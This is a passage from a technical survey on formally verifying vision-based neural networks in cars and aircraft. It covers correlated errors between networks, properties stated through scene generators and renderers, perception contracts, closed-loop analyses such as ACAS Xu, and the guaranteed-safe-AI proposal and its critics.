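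Suppose that, before verification, f and g each miss 1,000 of 100,000 images of stop signs, so p = 0.01. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

| Correlation | Signs that both miss | f's misses that violate the property |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 990 |
| 0.3 | 307 | 693 |
| 0.6 | 604 | 396 |

Suppose engineers then repair every violation and leave f otherwise unchanged. The verifier now reports the same result in all three cases, that the property holds. But f still misses one sign in 10,000 if the errors were independent, and about 60 in 10,000 if the correlation was 0.6.

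The highest figure is realistic for at least some networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers on small standard datasets, varying the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even among the networks that differed most, the correlation was close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

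They were interested in independence because it would save much testing. By their formula, it takes about 30,000 labelled images without a joint failure to show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that two networks fail together on fewer than one image in 10,000. If the errors were independent, it would be enough to show that each network fails on fewer than one image in 100, which takes about 370 images per network without an error. If the errors are correlated, this shortcut gives false confidence.

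Later studies also found shared errors, though the amount varies with the task:

- *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen ImageNet networks and found that their errors coincided more than those of different people did.
- *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten designs on images that record many wavelengths at each pixel. Of the pixels that at least one network misclassified, 30 percent defeated seven or more. The four best networks shared more of their errors than the average pair.
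- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of tests and 60 percent on another. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports weaker correlations, of about 0.25 to 0.28 on average, between language models that judged whether claims were true.

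None of these studies compared a driving network with a specification network, so we don't know which row of the table applies to any real car. But their results make it a poor default to assume that the two networks' errors are independent. Hard images remain hard for a network with a different design, and the best candidates for g may be the ones whose errors most resemble those of a good f.

An author can add more specification networks and require f to brake if any of them outputs "yes". The proof then leaves out only the signs that all of them miss, but there are more false alarms and the formula is larger. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, illustrate the limit of this approach with an image of a person, a bike and a dog. Both of their detectors find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog, so no way of combining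 their outputs can recover the dog.

People are a more independent check than another network. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the errors of people and vision models on a measure where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. The scores were only 0.15 to 0.45. This supports the approval step in *Talking with Verifiers*, since a person will often notice a box in the wrong place. But a person can only approve one image at a time, and g also has to be correct on images that nobody has seen.

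Different sensors can also help. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more than changing the training or the design did, but not enough to justify assuming independence. For a car, g might use a laser scanner while f uses the camera. The solver would then choose both inputs and could pair a camera image of an empty road with a laser scan of a stop sign. The property would have to exclude such pairs by requiring that both recordings come from the same scene.

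## Stating properties about the scene and generating the image from it

An engineer can keep a camera image and a laser scan consistent by starting from the scene and computing both recordings from it. Starting from the scene also helps when there is only a camera. Nobody can describe in pixels every image of a road with a lane marking, but anyone can describe the situation: the car is 2 metres from the marking and points 3 degrees away from it. A generator is a function, learned or physically modelled, that turns such a description into an image. With c for the description, G for the generator and f for the network under test, the property is

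for every c in C, f(G(c)) is within ε of the truth

The pedestrian property took the same form once a rendering procedure produced its images. The precondition limits only the numbers in c, for example to a distance between 0.4 and 3 metres and an angle between −2 and 10 degrees, so it is as short as the preconditions for ACAS Xu. The images also need no manual labels, because the distance that f should estimate is one of the numbers in c.

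### One network from the scene to the answer

If G is also a network, an engineer can feed its output into f. The result is one larger network whose inputs are the numbers in c, and a verifier treats it like any other network.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a camera has three pixels in a row, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and that it sees a white line at some position c between 0 and 2. The brightness of pixel i is

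xᵢ = ReLU(1 − |c − i|)

For a line at 0.5, G produces the image (0.5, 0.5, 0). ReLUs can also compute the absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so G is a small ReLU network. The exact position is x₁ + 2x₂, but training produced f = 0.9x₁ + 2x₂. The error is largest for a line at 1, where f returns 0.9. The property "for every c from 0 to 2, f(G(c)) is within 0.15 of c" therefore holds, and its precondition is the two inequalities 0 ≤ c and c ≤ 2.

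If all three pixels are white, f returns 2.9, which is not a valid position. But no line produces that image, so the verifier never checks it. The images G can make form a thin path through the cube of all three-pixel images, and images of static lie outside it. If the property had failed, the counterexample would have been a line position, which people can understand without looking at the image.

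### Simulators

Car makers already use simulators to train and test their networks, so a simulator is an obvious candidate for G. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) defined correctness using a set of states of the world and an "observation process" that turns each state into an input. In their example, a camera looks at an idealised road, and the state is the camera's sideways position and viewing angle. They divided the states into tiles and calculated an upper limit on the network's error for each tile. When two states produce the same image, their definition accepts either as the right answer.

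Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed the same reversal for driving simulators in *CAMUS*. They also split the network in two. A perception part recovers the relevant facts from the image, such as the number and positions of the pedestrians, and a reasoning part decides what the car should do. The property for the perception part p is

for every scene s, ‖s − p(G(s))‖ ≤ ε

An engineer would have to prove this only once, even if the car is sold in countries with different traffic rules, because only the reasoning part depends on the rules.

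In the paper's one example, the images are black with white pixels for obstacles, and the network must give a warning if there is a white pixel in the bottom half. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote that condition directly in pixels, so the example does not need a generator. They reported no results for it at the time. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of variables, and someone would have to translate the whole program into formulas that a solver accepts. They left that translation for later.

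### A learned decoder for a lane marking

It is easier to train a small network to imitate the simulator. Serrano and colleagues did this in *Generate and Verify* for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They took 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, cropped them, turned them black and white, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. Their generator, a decoder with two hidden layers of 64 units, was trained to produce these pictures from the car's distance and angle. They then divided the range of distances and angles into a grid of 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by half a degree, and ran a solver on each cell separately.

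In a second experiment, half of the pictures had a gap of varying width in the line. The scene variables did not include this width. Instead, the decoder received a third number, a latent variable whose meaning was learned during training.

| | Unbroken line | Line that may have a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the generator | Distance and angle | Distance, angle and one latent variable |
| Permitted error | 0.25 metres | 0.5 metres |
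| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved | 218 | 89 |
| Counterexample | 56 | 88 |
| No answer | 126 | 65 |

The first grid took 208 hours. In the counterexamples, the network failed close to the line when the car was turned one way, and about 3 metres from it when the car was turned the other way. This pattern is useful because an engineer can generate more training pictures for those situations.

Changing the latent variable could also move the line, so that the picture no longer matched the distance in c. The property would then require the network to give a wrong answer. Serrano and colleagues had to restrict the training to prevent this problem, which the named variables do not have.

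### The taxiing aircraft

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other improves both. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a GAN to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.

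A camera on the wing films the runway, and software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network uses these 128 numbers to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The generator is a second network that produces the picture from the true position and heading, plus two latent variables for whatever else differs between pictures, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Feeding the generator's output into the first network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.

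Katz and colleagues then followed the aircraft as it moved. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause, and the team calculated which cells the aircraft might reach next. Repeating this step gave two results:

- The aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side, as long as it starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error.
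- If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

For an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, the analysis was inconclusive. It probably cannot turn in time.

These results assume that the network updates the steering once a second. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis at higher rates. They could verify 90 percent of the starting conditions at one update per second, 76 percent at ten and none at a hundred. More frequent steering should make the aircraft safer, if anything, so the drop comes from the original analysis, which adds a little error at every step. Their own method treats the steering as continuous and verified 83 to 84 percent. However, it replaces the network in each cell with a simple linear formula plus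 a margin of error, and for about 80 percent of the cells the verifiers they tried could neither confirm nor refute that the margin was wide enough.

### Proving bounds on a renderer

A street, unlike a tiny grey runway, is too complex for a small decoder to draw convincingly. Modern graphics has better generators, such as the Gaussian splat, which represents a scene as a cloud of fuzzy coloured blobs fitted to photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate limits on every image such a scene can produce while the camera moves through a range of positions. A second paper with the same title (Ji, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) extends this to neural radiance fields, in which a network gives the colour and opacity of any point in space.

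To colour one pixel of a splat, the renderer does the following:

1. It converts the position of each blob from the scene's coordinates to the camera's.
2. It projects the blob onto the image plane.
3. It calculates how opaque the blob is at this pixel, which depends on how far the pixel is from the blob's centre.
4. It sorts the blobs by distance and blends their colours, with near blobs hiding those behind them.

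If aᵢ is the opacity of blob i at the pixel, step 4 multiplies the blob's colour by aᵢ and by (1 − aⱼ) for every blob j in front of it, then adds up the results.

Suppose now that the camera may be anywhere along a 10-centimetre line. Each quantity in the calculation then has a range of possible values, which the method bounds above and below by linear functions of the camera's position. Subtracting the camera's position in step 1 is already linear. Projection divides by the depth, which is not linear, so the method replaces the true curve with straight lines above and below it. This gives each pixel a darkest and a lightest possible value, and a standard verifier carries these ranges through the network under test.

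Sorting the blobs by depth is the difficult step. Ji and colleagues give an example with two white blobs of opacity 0.8 and 0.5. The first is at depth x and the second at x + 1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The first blob is always in front, so the true brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But a simple calculation treats the depths separately, as ranges from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, it has to allow either blob to be in front, and it puts the brightness between 0.6 and 1.2. The paper's method replaces sorting with a comparison for each pair of blobs. The difference in depth is exactly 1 whatever x is, so this method gives the correct answer of 0.9.

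Ji and colleagues used this to test an image classifier while the camera circled an object. They divided the circle into 62,832 small intervals for the splats and 3,142 for the radiance fields. The table compares the share of intervals in which the classifier was right on sampled images with the share in which they proved it is always right.

| Object | Generator | Right on samples | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
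| Aeroplane | Splat | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Car | Splat | 96.3% | 76.7% |
| Truck | Splat | 71.8% | 31.9% |
| Aeroplane | Radiance field | 25.6% | 22.8% |
| Car | Radiance field | 75.9% | 42.1% |

Properties were easier to prove for views that showed more of the object, such as the side of the aeroplane. For networks that locate an object, Ji and colleagues proved that detection was confident over 42 to 80 percent of the camera positions. For networks that estimate the object's position, they proved that the error was at most 20 percent over 22 to 70 percent of the camera positions.

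The intervals in the splat experiments are only about 0.006 degrees wide, and the test on the aeroplane took 19 hours. This is partly because the method bounds each pixel separately, which allows impossible combinations of pixel values, just as separate ranges for the hidden units allowed impossible combinations in Audi's network. Ji and colleagues report that the method handles scenes of up to a million blobs, though the largest scene they list has 617,371. The three objects in the classifier test have between 35,000 and 51,000 each.

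These are still the most realistic images in this line of work, and the variables have an exact physical meaning. However, each proof is about one particular aeroplane, so it resembles local robustness around a scene instead of a photograph. The method can also let parts of the scene vary. Ji and colleagues computed image bounds for trees whose colour, position or opacity changed, but they did not certify a network on those images.

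### What to do with everything that has no name

Two pictures taken from the same position can differ in light, weather and dirt on the lens. A GAN represents these differences with latent variables, but nobody knows which weather a value of 0.3 corresponds to. If a proof holds only for a range of latent values, its author therefore cannot say which conditions it covers.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that latent variables do more harm than good. (This is Yuang Geng, not the Geng who proposed activation patterns.) The paper's generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state. On a braking system and three standard control problems, its images were closer to the real ones than a GAN's, and the resulting bounds on how safely the system behaves were between 1.9 and 69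 times narrower. The drawback is that the proof covers only that one image for each state, and the real image may differ from it if, for example, the sun comes out.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the variation but represent it with a few named physical quantities, such as the lighting. Their generator takes these quantities and the state of the car as inputs, each with a range, so the precondition is a box of driving conditions that a person can read. They trained the generator on simulated pictures recorded together with these quantities, so the method works only for conditions that someone can measure or set.

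They tested their approach on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) had reduced the error that builds up from step to step by joining several control steps into one large network, but its method left over a third of this benchmark undecided.

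| Generator | Verification method | Cells proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Named conditions, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

All but three of the 1,825 undecided cells were still queued for analysis. Most of the failures have little to do with the network. At the benchmark's strongest braking, 7.93 metres per second squared, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. By that formula, a collision is unavoidable from about 32 percent of the starting conditions, and the failures make up about 35 percent of the cells.

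This is clear progress since the lane marking of 2020, although the images are still only 32 by 32 pixels. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's distance estimator, which uses transformer-style attention, because verifying it took too much computation. The replacement has an average error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the original. The need for a proof can therefore lead engineers to use a less accurate network.

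### Images that the generator cannot make

All these proofs cover only the images that G can produce. To check how much of the real variety G reproduces, Katz and colleagues measured its recall, which is the share of training pictures that G can match to within a chosen distance. For each training picture, they had a verifier search all values of the latent variables for the closest image G could make at the same position and heading.

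They had trained two versions of the small generator, and the measure exposed a serious fault in one of them, which drew only views between the dashes of the centre line. That version's distances were clearly larger, so they used the other one.

However, recall cannot detect a generator's failure to draw conditions missing from the test pictures. Those pictures all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway, and none showed rain. A generator can therefore reproduce every one of them and still be unable to draw rain.

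Pixel distance is also a poor guide to which differences between images matter. Katz and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has turned from white to black, or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 0.09. The first change might be an object on the runway, and the second might only be haze. A network's answer can also change after a tiny alteration, so it may give different answers for a real picture and a generated one close to it.

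In principle, an engineer can close this last gap by combining the generator with local robustness:

for every c in C and every image x within r of G(c), f(x) is within ε of the truth

If every real picture taken in situation c lies within r of G(c), this property also covers the real pictures. Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise in this way as future work. Choosing r is difficult because a value large enough to allow for a missing dash may also let the verifier erase or shift other markings, so that the picture no longer shows where the aircraft is. *QuantileGS* (2026) offers a statistical way to set such limits, using conformal bounds on the colour errors of Gaussian splats seen from new viewpoints. A conformal bound uses errors measured on known examples to set a limit that should hold for a new, similar example with a chosen probability. Engineers could widen the renderer's pixel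 ranges by that limit, but the guarantee would then hold only with that probability.

Another approach is to compare the network's outputs on the real and generated images. If f gives the same answer to both in every situation, a proof about the generated images carries over, even if they look odd. Geng and colleagues trained their generator partly on this criterion, and their results show that a generator can produce more accurate images but be much worse for verification. In a control problem where a car has to climb a hill, training only for image similarity gave an average image error of 0.0023 and an error of 0.248 in the network's action. Adding the new criterion raised the image error to 0.0029 but cut the action error to 0.018.

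However, this ties the generator to one network, so engineers may have to retrain the generator whenever they change f. The agreement is also only an average over sampled situations, while the proof needs it in every situation. Akinwande and colleagues, who compare images instead, acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces.

A verifier's search can reach a generator's worst images as well as a recogniser's rare mistakes. Katz and colleagues noticed that their generator often produced flawed images when a latent variable was close to its limits of −1 and 1, so they narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was sensible and hardly changed recall, but it shows that the set of images a proof covers can depend on a judgement about which generated images look right.

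### Which concepts have scene variables

This method suits lane markings very well because their appearance depends on a few measurable quantities, including the one the network should estimate. The same is true of a runway's centre line, or of a known vehicle whose distance the network estimates. Stop signs are harder, but the method could plausibly work for them because regulations fix their shape and colours. The variables might be the sign's distance, height, tilt and rotation, the direction and strength of the light, and perhaps the amount of fading. Snow, stickers or a branch in front of the sign would need additional variables.

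Each extra variable adds computing time. Serrano and colleagues divided two variables into 20 steps each. Dividing four variables the same way would produce 160,000 cells and take nine and a half years at their speed. Newer methods avoid much of this work by dividing a cell only where necessary. Geng and colleagues settled about 92 percent of a problem with four variables within 800 seconds, but only two of those variables affected the image.

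To state a property about "any pedestrian", an author can give one digital person variables such as height, position, walking direction and the angle of each joint. But other clothes or a wheelchair need another model, so the property needs a library of people, and nobody can show that the library is complete. A learned generator with latent variables could blend between thousands of photographed people, but then nobody could tell which people the proof covers. An author can still prove something useful about the people in the library, as Ji and colleagues did for one aeroplane.

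Even for the lane marking, the variables describe only the marking, so Serrano's generator never draws a parked car on top of it, a second line beside it or the shadow of a lamp post. This matters most for requirements about the absence of something. Proving that a car never brakes hard on a clear road would require G to produce every clear road, with every puddle, poster and drifting plastic bag that a network might mistake for a person.

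## Stating properties of the whole system instead of the network

People can describe whether a car brakes on a clear road without mentioning pixels. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggested that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary". They would instead specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system, or at least of a part large enough to have a precise requirement. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This requirement is an inequality between two lengths, and it is the same whichever sensors the car uses.

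Stating properties of the whole system is convenient, and it also fits what people care about, which is collisions. Recognition errors matter mainly when they lead to one. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the car is still safe if it stops in time for both. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, make a similar point about lanes. A lane is hard to define by the brightness of pixels, but a car is in its lane if |y| ≤ W/2, where y is its distance from the lane's centre and W is the lane's width. They add that an analysis of the whole system can disregard occasional misclassifications, because the physical world changes smoothly.

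Requirements of this kind can still be written incorrectly. Hsieh and colleagues wanted a robot driving between rows of corn to stay within 0.228 metres of the middle, so that it wouldn't hit the corn, and within 30 degrees of the row's direction. Their formula for the unsafe states joins the two violations with "and" instead of "or", so a robot that hits the corn at a shallow angle counts as safe, but anyone who reads the formula can find this mistake.

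### How wrong the distance may be

The brakes respond to the network's estimate of the distance, so a proof about the car needs a limit on the error in that estimate. In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from far away at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). It can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, and it must stop at least 5 metres from the obstacle. The network estimates the distance ten times a second. As soon as an estimate is 40 metres or less, the car brakes fully until it stops.

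1. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres, where v is the speed and a the deceleration.
2. With the gap of 5 metres, braking has to begin at a true distance of at least 30 metres.
3. The car travels 2 metres between estimates, so it may react up to 2 metres late.
4. The estimate may therefore exceed the true distance by at most 40 − 25 − 5 − 2 = 8 metres.

In general, if the car brakes at an estimate of T, must keep a gap of g and receives an estimate every Δt seconds, the largest safe overestimate is

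E = T − v²/(2a) − g − v·Δt

The limit tightens quickly as the car goes faster:

| Speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance (metres) | Largest safe overestimate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 27.75 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 8 |
| 22 | 30.25 | 2.55 |
| 24 | 36 | None |

At 24 metres per second, even perfect perception would not help, so the engineer has to make the car brake earlier or drive more slowly. The same is true at 20 metres per second if a wet road reduces the deceleration to 6 metres per second squared.

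Underestimates never cause a collision here, so a network that always outputs "0 metres" would satisfy the limit, but the car would never move. A useful specification also needs a requirement such as "do not brake for obstacles more than 60 metres away". The estimate must then stay above 40 metres at those distances, which allows an underestimate of almost 60 metres when the obstacle is 100 metres away.

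The 8-metre limit is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Between 40 and 30 metres the car receives five estimates, and it stops in time if any one is 40 metres or less. If each estimate had a 1 percent chance of being too high and the errors were independent, all five would be too high once in ten billion approaches. However, the five images show the same obstacle in the same fog, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again.

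### The condition on images comes back

Engineers have long split proofs about large systems by means of assume-guarantee reasoning, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed it for systems that contain deep networks. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide such a system into the controller and the moving vehicle on one side, and the camera and the network on the other. If A is an assumption about the network's estimates and P is the safety requirement, the proof has two parts:

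- whenever the estimates satisfy A, the controller and the vehicle satisfy P;
- the camera and the network always produce estimates that satisfy A.

Together they prove P for the whole system. In the braking example, A is the 8-metre limit, and a few lines of arithmetic prove the first part. The second part, for a network f, reads

for every image x that the camera could record with the obstacle at distance d, f(x) ≤ d + 8

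This precondition again covers all images that show a certain thing, and nobody can write it in terms of pixels. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this part infeasible, because it would require a model of the camera and of every condition in which it might operate. One of the network requirements they derive applies to "an input image that has ground truth" within certain limits. This states the limits on the aircraft's position precisely but doesn't define which images meet them. Seshia and colleagues' proposal therefore removes the images from the requirement, but the assumption still refers to them.

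Starting from a property of the whole system is still worthwhile. The 8 metres follow from the physics of the car, whereas researchers who verify local robustness often choose ε by convention. The precondition also refers to a true distance, so engineers can measure it with a laser during a test drive and compare it with the network's estimate. This lets them look for violations without defining an obstacle in pixels, although they cannot test every image.

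Researchers call such an assumption a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates to every true state of the vehicle. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means the network's estimate always lies in the permitted set in every environment under consideration. Correctness means the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted estimate it receives. For the braking car, M(d) contains every estimate up to d + 8. In practice, researchers prove correctness and test conformance.

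### Contracts for a lane and a taxiway

Hsieh and colleagues computed contracts for a simulated car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a network for detecting lane markings. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane's centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided them into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell they did the following:

1. They ran the network on at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that gives its typical estimate for each true position.
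2. A solver searched for the nearest estimate that would make the controller steer the car further off course.
3. The contract permits every estimate closer to the typical one than that.

A program checker then confirmed that the controller's code never increases the car's tracking error, a combined measure of its position and heading, as long as the estimates satisfy the contract. The team tested whether estimates from new simulated images satisfied it. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90 percent of the estimates lay in the permitted set, but near the lane's centre very few did. A car that is almost perfectly centred has so little error left to reduce that almost any misjudgement increases it slightly. This matters little, since such a car is in the safest place. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as probabilities that the car is safe, because the mix of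 situations in the test images may differ from that on real roads.

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied Boeing's experimental system for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, and derived their assumption without using the network. Their program starts from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or has turned more than 35 degrees, and works backwards to exclude every sequence of estimates that could lead there. This produces the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, like "at least one of the five estimates is 40 metres or less" for the braking car. The assumption still allows the network many mistakes. For example, if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and also points to the right, the network may report only one of these errors, because the controller turns left either way. The computation took 82 seconds even for a version with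 303 possible estimates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that the network satisfies the assumption, so they propose a monitor that checks the assumption while the aircraft is taxiing. The monitor has access only to the estimates, not the true position, so it has to be stricter than the assumption itself. For both networks they tried, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the taxi run got longer. An aircraft with this monitor would be safe in their model, but it would often have to stop.

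### How much confidence the tests give

An alternative is to accept that the network errs and calculate how often its errors lead to an accident. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for the same aircraft. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities estimated from 11,108 images. For instance, when the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network recognised this 67.5 percent of the time. A program combines the table with the aircraft's movements to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

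The counts come from a limited sample, so the team also computed intervals for this probability, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. They managed this for only four steps of taxiing before the computation reached its two-hour limit. The method assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. It also treats the errors at each step as independent, although an aircraft that turns into low sun may well get the same wrong estimate several times in a row.

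Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the assumption that conditions stay the same. One of their tests is a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. From 200 estimates at each of 576 locations, they calculated a range for every error probability, at a confidence level of 95 percent. A verifier showed that the vehicle would succeed with a probability of at least 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where it started. They then collected new data and calculated how confident one could be that the ranges still applied:

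| New data | Confidence that the ranges still apply | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions (4 sets) | 0.65 to 0.78 | 100% |
| Biased estimates (10 sets) | 0 | 2.5% to 50.5% |

The calculation clearly detects a large change, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, which they could not classify with certainty. The confidence in the table is also the median over all locations, so up to half of them may fit the ranges less well, and the vehicle may pass through those locations.

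Other recent work tries to make the untested part smaller. *ScenicProver* (2025) analyses a car that has to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Where conditions suit the radar and the laser, the manufacturers guarantee an accurate distance. In other conditions, the car's perception is tested in simulation with a target confidence of 99.9 percent. The program then combines all the evidence into one probability for the whole car, which depends on the guarantees and on how closely the simulator resembles real roads. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses different error bounds for different states of the vehicle, because a network's error often depends on the state. This would help a lot for the braking car, because a large error at 200 metres does no harm.

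### When the contract fails

Miao and colleagues show that a system can become unsafe when a contract is broken. In a driving simulator, a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from another car, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. When the controller received the true distances, the car was safe in all 54. When it received estimates from LaneNet and YOLOv8n, a small and now dated object detector, the car was safe in only 9, all in clear weather. In the other 45, to which the team had deliberately added fog or rain, it hit the other car or left its lane.

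They then used a learned contract in reverse. Given an estimate, the contract returns the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In the braking example, an estimate of 40 metres could mean a true distance as short as 32, so the car would behave as if the distance were 32. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe cases safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of only 2.8 percent.

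Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is safe if the contract holds and if whatever protects a riskier state also protects a less risky one. On test data the contract held 91.2 percent of the time, and in all 12 remaining failures the true state lay outside the returned set. The second condition is reasonable for distance, because braking for a nearer car is also safe if the car is further away. It is less reasonable for steering, where a correction that saves a car at the left edge of its lane could push a car at the right edge out of the lane.

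Engineers can also restrict a contract to conditions in which it is likely to hold. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked out when an aircraft can land safely by camera and when a drone can fly safely through a series of gates. Their method can also identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. This fits another recommendation by Seshia and colleagues, that a system should rely on assumptions it can monitor while it operates. An aircraft can calculate the height of the sun from the time and its own position, without using an image. An assumption such as "nothing unfamiliar is in view" is much harder to monitor.

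### ACAS Xu in flight

The ACAS Xu networks don't take images as input, and they satisfied most of the properties that Reluplex was able to prove or disprove. But each property covers a single piece of advice, and whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran therefore verified the networks and the aircraft together. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

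Bak and Tran's program starts from the collisions and works backwards, one second at a time. For each earlier state, it runs the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It rounds the networks' inputs to keep the number of states finite. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a complete path to a collision, which Bak and Tran then replayed on the original networks without rounding the inputs.

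Finding one usually took less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into the path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180° to +180°. Bak and Tran suspect this jump was the cause. The jump comes from the same angle convention that left the mirror-image cases out of the third property.

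Ordinary testing would probably have missed some of these cases. In simulations of random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitudes were converging, or about one collision per 21 million encounters. They proved the system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. They found another collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The networks were an early prototype, so these results are not evidence about equipment in service.

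The requirement on the whole ACAS Xu system was easy to state, and checking it exposed dangers that the properties of single networks had not ruled out. If a camera replaced the perfect sensors, the same analysis would also need a contract.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends the idea from vehicles to AI systems in general. Seshia is a co-author, as is Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team. In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

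- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must be true in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which establishes that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the model.

The specification can refer to anything the world model represents, such as distances or the dose of a drug, so it doesn't have to be written in terms of pixels. The difficulty shifts to building the world model, which, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur.

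Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the most serious dangers. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about the symbols in a model, not the physical world. He also thought that, for these dangers, people cannot model the world in enough detail or measure its current state precisely enough. This is the problem of conformance on a much larger scale. A guarantee for the braking car needs a limit on the error of one estimate, but a guarantee that an AI system's advice will never help start an epidemic would need a model of biology and of what people do with the advice.

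Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the system is used. A model can also make up for missing knowledge by allowing for more possibilities than can really occur, just as a contract that permits errors of 8 metres is safe for a network that never errs by more than 3. But Seshia and colleagues warned in 2017 that a model of city traffic that allows for too much would probably produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

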